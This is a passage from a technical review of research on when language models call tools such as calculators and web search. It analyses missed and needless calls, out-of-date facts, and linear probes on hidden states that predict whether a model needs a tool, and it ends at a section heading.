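The fact that a model needed a tool doesn't show that a skipped call would have improved its answer. Wu and colleagues can check this because they also ran every question with a forced call. Their clearest case of underuse is Mistral-3.1-24B squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits. It got almost none right without the calculator, 66% when it had to use it, and 35% when it could choose. When it could choose, it skipped the calculator on 305 of the 656 problems where calling would have helped, a call rate of 54%, and used it on 204 of the 344 where calling wouldn't have helped, a rate of 59%.

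On the entity task, the same model scored 0.70 when it chose whether to search and 0.83 when it was forced to search. The paper's main results show that it never chose to search, although searching would have raised its score on 51% of the entities. Another table in the paper gives the same scores but lists 172 searches, so the lower score is more certain than the claim that the model never searched.

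On the 314 short factual questions from BFCL, Mistral searched about 80% of the time and matched the 0.69 it scored when forced to search. The wording of the entity task may partly explain why it searched less there. Each prompt asks the model to "tell me what you know about" the entity, which could be taken literally as a request to answer from memory.

How often Llama-3.2-3B calls a calculator depends heavily on the set-up. It called one on 28% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but on 97% to 100% of the problems in Wu and colleagues' three calculator tests. In those three tests, it got almost nothing right with the calculator, as the last section described for short products. If it used the tool as badly in Cheng and colleagues' study, many of the 1,559 calls it skipped there would not have helped.

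GPT-OSS-120B chose better but searched too rarely. With Perplexity as the search provider, a search would have improved its descriptions of 173 entities, but it failed to search for 94 of them. It searched for the other 79 (46%), and for 65 (20%) of the 327 entities where a search wouldn't have helped. Searching every time would have raised its score from 0.72 to 0.78. On 500 questions based on real users' requests, it scored 0.57 when it chose whether to search, compared with 0.53 when it never searched and 0.45 when it always did.

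Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-3.1-24B and GPT-5.5 skipped a large share of the few useful calculator calls on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems with large numbers. If GPT-5.5 had used the calculator only where it turned out to help, it would have called it on 4% of the problems, or about 50, and raised its score from 0.72 to 0.76. It actually called the calculator on 29% of the problems, about seven times as many as could have helped, but still missed some useful calls and scored 0.73. The remaining 24% of answers were wrong with or without the calculator, which can't correct a mistake in setting up the problem.

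GPT-5.5 had similar trouble with the entities. It searched nearly as often as it would have with perfect hindsight, but gained nothing on average. Its main problem was choosing which entities to search for, and a general instruction to search more or less wouldn't fix that.

### Where the model knows least

A model should be most willing to call a tool on questions it almost never answers correctly alone. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time without tools. The researchers suggest that the models wrongly treat the problem as already solved, but they don't test that explanation separately or give a rate for these missed calls.

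Their GSM8K results give a rough lower bound on how often other models answered directly. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls per attempt on complex problems, defined as those it got right less than half the time without tools, so at least 80% of those attempts contained no call. By the same reasoning, GLM-4.6 answered directly in at least 90% of its attempts at such problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in at least 67%.

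The bound is weak for the two models named first. Gemini 3 averaged 0.88 calls per complex problem and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.92, so at least 12% and 8% of their attempts, respectively, included no call. Those averages seem to fit poorly with frequent failures to call, but such failures are still possible because some attempts may have contained several calls and because the 20% group is narrower and includes AIME contest problems.

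It is also uncertain how many of the skipped calls would have helped. GPT-5.2 had only about 60 complex problems. When a strong model nearly always fails a grade-school problem, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong, and running Python would fix neither. GLM-4.6's accuracy on its complex problems rose from 26% to 55% when it had the interpreter, but at most a tenth of its attempts included a call. Calls can therefore explain at most 10 points of that rise, and some of the rest is probably the sorting effect described earlier.

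### Facts that have changed

Facts can go out of date when the world changes after a model's training data end. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) separates slow-changing facts, which a model can usually recall, from fast-changing ones, which it should look up. For example, a model can rely on memory for Tim Cook's association with Apple but should search for Apple's newest chip. To teach this difference, Qian and colleagues built 1,287 training questions that mix both kinds of fact, with about one step in five requiring a tool.

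Facts that change slowly still go out of date, and a model has less reason to check them. Suppose one in eight large companies replaces its chief executive each year. Eighteen months after a model's training data end, about 18% of its answers about who runs these companies would be out of date, even if it had learned every name. Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast this kind of fact changes, how old the training data are, and how well the model learned the fact.

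Repeated no-tool runs don't reliably detect when a model needs a search because a fact has changed. A model that has firmly learned the old fact will give the same answer ten times out of ten. An up-to-date answer key marks those answers wrong, so the question is correctly labeled as needing a tool. But if the key is as old as the training data, the answers count as right, and a search that would have corrected them looks unnecessary. Rules based on the model's uncertainty, such as FLARE's, can also miss this need.

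A fact can also go out of date during a conversation. Suppose a user asks whether a flight is on time, and the model checks and reports that it is. Three hours later, the user asks whether to leave for the airport. The earlier result is still in the text, and unless the software adds timestamps, the model can't determine how old it is, so it may reuse the result without checking again.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), by Cheng, Fan and others, varies the time between messages and compares models' decisions to call a tool or answer directly with what people think the model should do. By default, models behaved as though no time had passed, relying on old results when they should have called the tool again. They also sometimes repeated calls whose results were still fresh. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalized measure of agreement with people's choices.

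This shows that telling a model the time isn't enough to make it use the time sensibly. It doesn't show how often the models gave wrong answers, because they were judged against people's preferences, not by whether a new call would have changed the result. People may want to recheck a flight that is still on time, and they would be right to, given the consequences of missing it. Prompting helped most models only a little, while further training looked more promising.

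### Why missed calls go unnoticed

Missed tool calls are harder to notice than needless ones. A needless call appears in the log, adds to the bill and makes the user wait. When a model skips a call it needed, the only evidence is its answer, which is often as fluent as a correct one. The user usually can't spot the error because they asked about something they didn't know.

In counts from Cheng and colleagues, 22% to 29% of each model's direct answers on TruthfulQA were to questions the model can't answer reliably. On arithmetic, the share was 7% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for Llama-3.2-3B. Not all of these answers were wrong, but a developer can't distinguish them from the reliable ones using the log alone.

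Ordinary benchmarks hide the problem too. A test that scores only final answers records a missed search as an error, so readers may conclude that the model lacks knowledge when it could have searched for the answer but didn't.

To find missed calls, developers have to take a sample of direct answers and rerun those questions, forcing the model to call the tool. This can take many reruns. Of the 2,036 direct answers Qwen3-8B gave on arithmetic, 140 were to problems that needed the calculator, so a developer would rerun about 15 questions to find each one. If the two answers to an arithmetic problem differ, the developer can use the calculator's result to tell which is right, but if an answer changes after a web search, the developer knows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

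### What a missed call costs

A mismatch rate counts a needless call and a missed one as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose a needless call has a penalty of 1 and a missed call has a penalty of L. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's choices then have a total penalty of 1,526 + 140L. Never calling would have a total of 578L, because the model would miss every call it needed, and always calling would have a total of 3,422. The model's own choices have the lowest total of the three only when L is between about 3.5 and 13.5. The next table gives this range for each model.

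| Model | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 to 13.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 to 4.6 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 1.8 to 3.0 |

A developer would do better to remove the tool below the range and to require a call every time above it. Llama-3.2-3B has no range on arithmetic because it called the tool more often on problems that didn't need it than on problems that did, so either never calling or always calling is always better than letting the model choose.

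Most of the ranges are narrow, and real stakes easily push L above them. A calculator costs almost nothing to run, which makes L very large. If a search costs half a cent and skipping a needed one lowers the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, L passes 13.5 once a right answer is worth about 34 cents. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would pay far more than that, though someone settling a bet might not.

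This calculation assumes that a needed call always helps and that a needless one does no harm beyond the resources it uses. Neither assumption holds for web search, so the stakes would have to be higher than the calculation suggests for searching every time to be the best rule. The calculation also treats all missed calls as equally harmful, although a model that skips a search and admits it doesn't know does much less damage than one that invents an answer. Wu and colleagues' factuality score can't show this difference, because it gives a refusal zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

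## Do a model's hidden states show that it needs a tool?

A simple classifier that takes only the hidden state at the end of a question can often predict, before the model writes anything, whether the model would get the answer wrong without a tool. The best of these classifiers rank a question that needed a tool above one that didn't about 96% of the time. They do less well on general factual questions than on arithmetic. It is also unclear how far they detect the limits of a particular model's knowledge, because many of the questions they flag would look hard to anyone.

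### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a hidden state. Sun and colleagues built probes in four steps to predict whether a model needs a tool.

1. They made the model answer 900 training tasks from When2Tool without tools. A wrong answer meant that the task needed a tool (label 1), and a right answer meant that it didn't (label 0).
2. They ran the model over each task once more and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That state can reflect the whole question, because each token's hidden state draws on all the text before it. The model also computes the first token of its reply from it.
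3. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of need as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Here h is the hidden state, and w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results. Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that best match the labels.
4. They tested the probe on 2,250 tasks that it hadn't seen.

The last step is essential because a classifier with far more inputs than tasks can match its training labels perfectly without learning anything that holds for new tasks. Sun and colleagues had only 900 tasks, and they joined the hidden states from all layers, which for Llama-3.3-70B gives 81 × 8,192 = 663,552 numbers per task. They also penalized large weights to limit overfitting.

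A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If it succeeds, the model's later layers could in principle extract the same information just as easily, but the probe's success doesn't show that they do.

### Two ways to score a probe

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question that needed a tool than to a random question that didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose three questions needed a tool and scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two didn't and scored 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each question in the first group with each in the second gives six pairs. The probe ranks all of them correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

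AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, but software that must either call or not call has to choose one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) scores the yes-or-no predictions at a given cut-off:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of correct predictions of "needed" and "not needed". FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of times the probe missed a need. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe scores about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to need.

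MCC is useful when most questions have the same label. If 20 questions in 100 need a tool, a rule that always predicts "not needed" is right 80% of the time but never identifies a question that needs one. A probe that flags 20 questions, 12 of them correctly, is right 84% of the time, which is only slightly better. Its MCC is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / 1,600 = 0.5. Cheng and colleagues call values from 0.3 to 0.5 moderate to good and values above that good to strong. Yet this probe misses 8 of the 20 questions that need a tool, and 8 of its 20 flags are wrong.

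### Earlier evidence that models register what they know

Researchers predicted a model's success from its internal states before anyone applied the idea to tools. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without first proposing one. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, they were still informative but no longer matched how often the models were right. The estimates also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, as they should if they track whether the model can answer with the information it has.

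Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe that predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about a person or thing, using only the model's hidden states for the name. Mallen and colleagues' rule of searching for obscure subjects is similar, but it uses Wikipedia page views instead of hidden states.

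In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found some features that were active for names the model recognized and others that were active for names it didn't. Changing the strength of these features while the model ran could make it refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the features affect what the model does.

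Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can happen even when the model doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

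That error matters for tool use because a model can recognize the subject of a question without knowing the answer. Known-entity features could help it decide to search for information about an unfamiliar person, yet fail to show that it needs to look up an obscure fact about a famous one.

### Probes for the need for a tool

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) applied the approach to tool calls. Its method, MeCo, asks a model whether it needs a tool, then uses a score computed from the hidden state to decide whether to trust the model's yes or no. The scores differed noticeably between correct and incorrect replies, and decisions based on them were more accurate than decisions based on the probability the model assigned to "yes". However, MetaTool, one of the two benchmarks, gives each question the same label for every model, so success on it shows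 that hidden states reflect the kind of question asked, but not that they reflect what the particular model can answer.

Sun and colleagues derived their labels from each model's own failures, and their probes predicted those labels well. The table gives AUROC on the test tasks. The last column estimates the AUROC of a classifier given only each task's difficulty level. The estimate uses each model's no-tool accuracy at each level across the whole benchmark.

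| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Difficulty level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

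The signal appears in more than one part of the network. A probe on the middle layer alone scored between 0.84 and 0.92, and one on the last layer scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Just 90 labelled tasks were enough to reach an AUROC of at least 0.81 on every model.

All six models have their lowest score on medium tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's uncertainty at the boundary of what it can do, but their labels also contribute. Each label comes from one no-tool run, and on medium tasks the outcome of a single run often depends on chance. If the chance of failure were spread evenly from 0 to 1 over a set of questions, a probe that read that chance perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 5/6, or about 0.83, against single-run labels. Labels based on many runs would show how much of the dip comes from this noise.

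Cheng and colleagues trained probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, using 70% of their questions for training and the rest for testing. On arithmetic, MCC passed 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and later layers for most models. On TruthfulQA, the regions above 0.4 were much smaller, and only the two Llama models showed reasonable results, close to the end of the question. Llama-3.1-70B was also weaker on TruthfulQA, where its probes reached 0.4 at 40% of the positions tested, compared with 86% on arithmetic. With hundreds of probes, some will do well on the test set by luck, so the size of these regions is better evidence than the best single score.

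Cheng and colleagues also ran two models with software that forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted that one was needed and blocked calls otherwise. Any remaining mismatch between need and calls must then come from the probe's errors, so this setup measures the probe's accuracy more directly.

| Model and test | Errors if always predicting "not needed" | Probe's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14% | 9% |
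| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 26% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28% | 16% |

The first column uses the share of all questions that needed the tool, which may differ slightly in the test set. Llama's probe is useful on both tests, but Qwen's probe removes only about a third of the errors on arithmetic and a quarter on TruthfulQA.

Cheng and colleagues think the two tests gave different results because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression, while it is hard to judge the difficulty of a factual question from its wording. Another possible reason is that TruthfulQA provided only about 570 training questions, compared with 2,800 for arithmetic. Its questions also tend to elicit popular misconceptions, so a model may process a false belief in much the same way as a true one.

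The signal is also weak on more ordinary factual questions. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi et al., 2025) trained a small neural network to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using the middle-layer state at the last token of the question. For Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the network was right 73.8% of the time. The model answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 72.5% of the time. The paper's error rates imply an MCC of about 0.27, which is better than the raw percentage suggests but still low. Using the state after the model had written its answer raised the MCC only to about 0.32, so most of what the network could detect was already present before the answer began.

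### Which kind of help a question requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether hidden states also show what kind of outside help a request calls for. They labelled each request on three yes-or-no properties:

- *Source*: whether the information must come from outside, or is already in the request or the model's weights.
- *Transformation*: whether the request requires calculation, comparison or other processing beyond looking something up.
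- *World effect*: whether carrying it out changes something, such as making a booking.

Paying the largest of this month's utility bills, for example, requires outside information (source), a comparison (transformation) and an action (world effect). The three properties give eight classes. Probes trained on 1,600 requests identified all three properties correctly in 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests, depending on which of four open models supplied the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes worked best at layer 14 for source, layer 7 for transformation and layer 16 for world effect, so the information was available by the middle of the network.

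These labels describe the request and are the same for every model. A chemistry question counts as answerable from the weights whether or not the model in use knows any chemistry. Choo and colleagues therefore show that hidden states represent what a user wants well, but their results can't show whether those states also reflect the limits of the model's own knowledge.

### Probes compared with asking the model

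Probes predict the need for a tool better than asking the same models directly. When Cheng and colleagues asked four models whether a tool was necessary, the MCC between their replies and actual need ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, it was −0.04 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.19 for Qwen3-4B, the best of the four. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 questions, so its MCC is undefined. Choo and colleagues gave their models four worked examples and asked them to classify requests in words. The models got all three properties right on only 54% to 69% of requests. Wu and colleagues also found that a classifier on hidden states estimated need better than the model's own report.

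Sun and colleagues conclude from a similar gap that models "already know" when they need a tool. But the comparison favours the probe, which learns from hundreds or thousands of examples labelled with the model's successes and failures, while the model gets four examples or none. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance in their own comparison. A model trained on the same examples might report much more accurately when it needs a tool.

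### Self-knowledge or questions that look hard?

A larger problem is that a probe can predict need correctly even if nothing inside the model represents its chance of success, because the probe can learn about the model's ability from the training labels. After a prompt such as 867 × 671, the hidden state reflects the fact that the question is a product of two three-digit numbers, and the labels show that this model usually gets such products wrong. The probe can then learn to associate that type of question with needing a tool.

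*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes this problem for factual questions. Suppose a model is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A probe trained on its errors may learn only to detect history questions, and would then predict that the model can't answer a question about Lincoln. The paper introduces a measure, AQE, to estimate the total effect of such shortcuts, since nobody can list them all in advance.

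The invented names in When2Tool are a less clear case. A probe might detect that the model has never encountered a name, which is a fact about the model and useful for deciding whether to search. But invented names are unfamiliar to every model, and they may also share a recognizable style. So a high score on these questions doesn't show that a probe can identify which real facts one model has learned and another hasn't.

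A developer whose users always send the same kinds of arithmetic problem, for example, can ignore the difference, because a probe that recognizes long numbers is enough to save calculator calls. The difference matters when users send other kinds of questions, because a probe that has learned to link long numbers with failure can't help with an obscure historical date. It also matters when questions look equally hard but the model knows the answers to only some of them.

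Four tests would help to separate the two explanations.

| Test | Result if the probe detects only visible difficulty | Who has run it for tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text of the question alone | The text classifier does as well as the probe | Choo and colleagues, with labels shared by all models |
| Score the probe within one difficulty level | The score falls towards chance | Sun and colleagues |
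| Use the probe on new kinds of question | The score falls towards chance | Sun and colleagues, with mixed results |
| Predict one model's need from another model's hidden states | The other model's states work as well | Neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues |

### A classifier that sees only the text

Choo and colleagues compared their probes with three classifiers that did not use the tested models' hidden states. Two counted words or short strings of letters, and the third used E5, a separate program that converts a sentence into a vector. The classifiers got all three properties right on 83% to 86% of test requests, 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points below the probes, depending on the model and the classifier.

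This gap can't be evidence of self-knowledge, because the labels don't depend on the model. The probes must have done better because a large language model represents the meaning of a request better than the simpler methods do. A probe that predicts whether the model needs a tool could beat the same three baselines for the same reason. A fair baseline has to represent the meaning of the text about as well as the tested model does, such as another language model fine-tuned on the same questions and labels.

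Misleading wording weakens the probes too. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests, each worded to suggest the wrong label for one of the three properties. One request quotes a figure from a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that figure. The title suggests a need for live data, although the answer is in the request. The probes got all three properties right on 58% to 62% of the requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat the best text classifier by about 18 points on requests that were misleading about world effect, 11 points on transformation and 8 points on source. Source is the property closest to need, but the 8-point difference could easily be chance, since the probe was right on 56 of those 77 requests and the text classifier on 50.

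*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran a stricter version of this test outside tool use. It used a model's hidden states early in an answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. Across questions, a baseline that included signs of the question's difficulty predicted this about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model had attempted the same question twice.

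Difficulty is the same for two attempts at the same question, so the remaining signal must reflect how each attempt is going. This is good evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about more than difficulty. But the signal isn't available before the first word of the answer, because no attempt has begun, so it can't inform a decision made at that point.

### Scores within one difficulty level

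Sun and colleagues' probes easily pass the simplest form of the test. Difficulty level alone would give an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 across levels and 0.5 within a single level, while the probes scored 0.83 to 0.96 within levels.

But each level still contains 15 kinds of task, which are easy to tell apart. At the easy level, one task is to name the capital of France and another is to compute the MD5 hash of "hello", which few models could do unaided. Suppose a model solved every easy task of 11 kinds and none of the other 4. A probe that recognized only the kind of task would then have an AUROC of 1 at the easy level. The better test is to score the probe among tasks of the same kind and level, such as 50 easy schedule problems. Sun and colleagues don't report that score. Many of these groups would also need a wider range of difficulty, since AUROC is undefined when a model gets every task right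 or every task wrong.

Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. They then used each probe to steer the model's tool calls. At settings where both led to about 0.46 calls per task, the model was right 84.8% of the time with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Labels from the model's own runs therefore helped only slightly at that setting, and the two probes also differed in the number and kind of training tasks. Sun and colleagues say the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues.

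### New kinds of question

The most informative test so far is to try a probe on material it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on arithmetic and invented facts can't learn from its labels which trivia questions a model will fail, so if it could predict those failures, that would suggest that the hidden states carry some general sign that the model is about to fail.

Sun and colleagues took the probe they had trained on When2Tool for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and applied it unchanged to six public sets of factual questions. They compared it with probes trained on each set.

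| Question set | Test questions | AUROC, When2Tool probe | AUROC, probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 250 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 250 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 250 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bamboogle | 63 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 250 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The transferred probe scores well below the 0.95 it reached on When2Tool, so much of that score depended on features of the benchmark. It still scores well above chance on all six sets, although other researchers wrote these questions for other purposes and the hard ones aren't marked by huge numbers. On Natural Questions and 2WikiMultihopQA, it nearly matches a probe trained on the same dataset, which is hard to explain if it learned only the surface features of hard When2Tool tasks.

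Some of the difficulty visible in a question's wording could still transfer. A question about a famous film looks easier than one about a minor medieval bishop, regardless of which model answers. Multi-step question sets such as HotpotQA also include comparison questions, which a model can often get right by guessing.

Sun and colleagues' other transfer test is weaker than it sounds. They trained probes on three of the five single-call environments in each category and report that these probes worked about as well as probes trained on all five. But they tested the probes on all five environments, including the three used for training, and compared overall accuracy and number of calls instead of AUROC on the two new environments. Choo and colleagues also kept five domains out of the main part of their training data, and 400 of their 920 test requests come from those domains.

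### Another model's hidden states

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests self-knowledge most directly. It treats a hidden state as a combination of public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information about the model itself, such as whether it retrieved a memory. To separate the two, the paper trains a classifier to predict whether one model answers a question correctly, using another model's hidden states for the same question. If those states work as well as the first model's own, the prediction didn't require private information.

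A researcher could train one probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states and another on Llama-3.1-8B's, both with labels for whether Qwen needed the tool. The most useful test questions would be those where only one model needs the tool. Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems include many of these, since they found that Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 14% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 41%.

Even then, simple patterns could explain some of the disagreement. Llama might fail at nearly all three-digit multiplication while Qwen usually succeeds, and a probe could learn that from the form of the problem. A cleaner test would use similarly worded questions about equally well-known facts, where each model knows some facts that the other doesn't. If Qwen's states predicted Qwen's failures on these questions better than Llama's states did, that would be strong evidence that the probe detects more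 than how difficult a question looks.

### Why utility is harder to predict than need

A probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed the whole question but before any tool result exists. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues' classifier for utility was less reliable than their classifier for need. For example, nothing in the request about "Sky Blue" would have revealed that the search engine would return pages about football clubs.

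Suppose a model needs help on 50 questions out of 100, and a search supplies the missing answer for 30 of those 50. Nothing in the questions indicates which 30. A probe that detects need perfectly has an AUROC of 1 for need. If a developer uses the same scores to predict utility, the AUROC compares each of the 30 questions that benefit from a search with each of the 70 that don't, which makes 2,100 pairs. The probe ranks 1,500 pairs correctly and ties on the other 600. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC for utility is 1,800 / 2,100, or 0.86. Even with this score, the probe can't do better than chance at choosing which searches will work among the 50 questions where the model needs help. Researchers who report a utility score should also report it for only the questions that need help.

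Utility labels are also noisier, because each one compares two runs and luck in either run can change the label. In the earlier example of a useless tool, about 13% of questions appeared to benefit by luck alone, and no classifier could learn to predict which ones.

How much utility differs from need depends on the tool. For a model that uses a calculator competently, the two are nearly the same. The outcome of a search is partly predictable. An engine will probably find the date of a well-documented treaty but probably won't find what two people said in private. A classifier can learn such patterns from past searches, but they depend on the search engine as well as the model, so a developer who switches engines may have to collect new labels for utility, though the labels for need would still be valid.

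## Why does the internal signal not decide the call?

A probe can often predict from a model's hidden state that the model needs a tool, but the model's calls match that need only loosely. In Cheng and colleagues' published counts, the Matthews correlation coefficient between need and calls ranges from −0.07 to 0.23 across four models and two tests. They describe this as a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model registers that it needs a tool but fails to act on it. The evidence that the model doesn't use available information when deciding whether to call a tool is good on arithmetic and weaker on factual questions. It is less certain that the model "knows" something and then disregards it, because habit, the prompt, or the tool's likely output may also influence its calls.

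### Two stages and two probes

Cheng and colleagues divide the decision into two stages, cognition and execution. In cognition, the model estimates internally whether it needs the tool. In execution, it turns that estimate into a call or a direct answer. Nobody can observe the estimate, so the researchers use the need probe's prediction in its place.

They also trained an action probe on the same hidden states to predict whether the model would call the tool, regardless of need. Action was easier to predict than need. For Llama-3.1-70B on TruthfulQA, the action probe reached an MCC of 0.4 at 90% of the positions tested, while the need probe reached it at 40%. This is unsurprising, because the model computes its first output token from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and that token begins either a call or an answer.

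Each probe has a vector of weights, w_c for need and w_a for action. Their cosine similarity measures how far the two vectors point the same way:

cos = (w_c · w_a) / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_a‖).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. The reasoning is that if a high estimate of need directly caused a call, the vectors should line up. In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, they partly line up in the middle layers. In the late layers, the cosine falls close to zero at the last token, just before the model produces its first output. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

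### What a cosine near zero can show

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, so chance would give about 0.011. A low cosine is only weak evidence against a link between need and action, though a high one would have been strong evidence for it. The TruthfulQA cosine, averaged over the last 20 layers, was 0.078, which is small but well above the chance level for a single layer.

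Two probes can give the same scores even when the cosine between their weight vectors is low. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, and the need probe uses only one of them while the action probe uses only the other. The weight vectors are at right angles, yet the probes give every question the same score. Numbers in real hidden states are often correlated, so the correlation between the two probes' scores on new questions would be a better measure.

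The training sets are also small. TruthfulQA provided about 570 training questions, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so many different weight vectors can separate the training labels equally well. One could check for this by training two need probes on different halves of the questions. If those two probes also had a low cosine, the low cosine between need and action would mean little.

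Whether a model needs a tool is also nearly unrelated to whether it calls one, so probes trained to predict the two would tend to point in different directions anyway. In that case, the cosine similarity between the probes restates the mismatch and doesn't explain it.

### How the tracing assigns blame

To find out which stage goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues compared each question's actual need for a tool with the need probe's prediction and the model's action. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the probe at the last token and last layer. They counted a first-stage error when the probe was wrong and the model acted as it predicted, and a second-stage error when the probe was right but the model acted wrongly. Second-stage errors were far more common for both models on both tests.

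This result depends heavily on the probe's accuracy. The method attributes a wrong action to the second stage if the probe was right and to the first stage if it was wrong, so with a perfect probe it would attribute every wrong action to the second stage, whatever happened inside the model. A separate program that sees only the text of the question could predict whether a tool is needed with 90% accuracy, with errors unrelated to the model's. With that program as the probe, the method would attribute 90% of the model's wrong actions to a failure to act on its knowledge, even though the correct predictions came from the other program.

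The tracing may also include questions the probe was trained on. Cheng and colleagues say they trace "each sample" and don't mention leaving out the 70% they used for training. TruthfulQA provides so few training questions that the probe could fit their labels almost perfectly. If it made no errors on those and was wrong on 20% of the rest, its overall error rate would be only 6%, and the first stage would look far more reliable than it is.

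Memorization could also explain a related finding. Many of the mismatches occur where the need probe's output is close to 0 or 1, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the gap isn't due to uncertainty about need. But a probe that has memorized its training questions also gives outputs close to 0 or 1 on those questions.

### When the probe makes the decision

The last section's test, where the need probe forced or blocked each call, used only held-out questions, so it avoids this problem. The table shows how often calls and need disagreed. Its rate for never calling comes from the full set of questions.

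| Model and test | Model decides | Never call | Probe decides | Least possible share of second-stage errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% | 45% |

The last column follows from the others. Even if every probe error fell on a question where Qwen3-8B also acted wrongly, those errors would account for only 9.4 of the model's 41.6 points on arithmetic, leaving at least 77% for the second stage.

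On arithmetic, most of the errors belong to the second stage as Cheng and colleagues define it. On TruthfulQA, the first stage could account for up to 65% of Qwen3-8B's errors and 55% of Llama's. If the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, those shares would be about 20% and 16%. The held-out figures don't determine where the actual shares fall within these ranges, but the probe is wrong on one question in five, which is a considerable source of error.

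Taking the calculator away from Qwen3-8B on arithmetic would have reduced the mismatch by about 27 points, compared with 32 for the probe. Taking it away from Llama-3.1-8B would have slightly increased the mismatch, while the probe reduced it by 23 points.

### Reasons to call other than need

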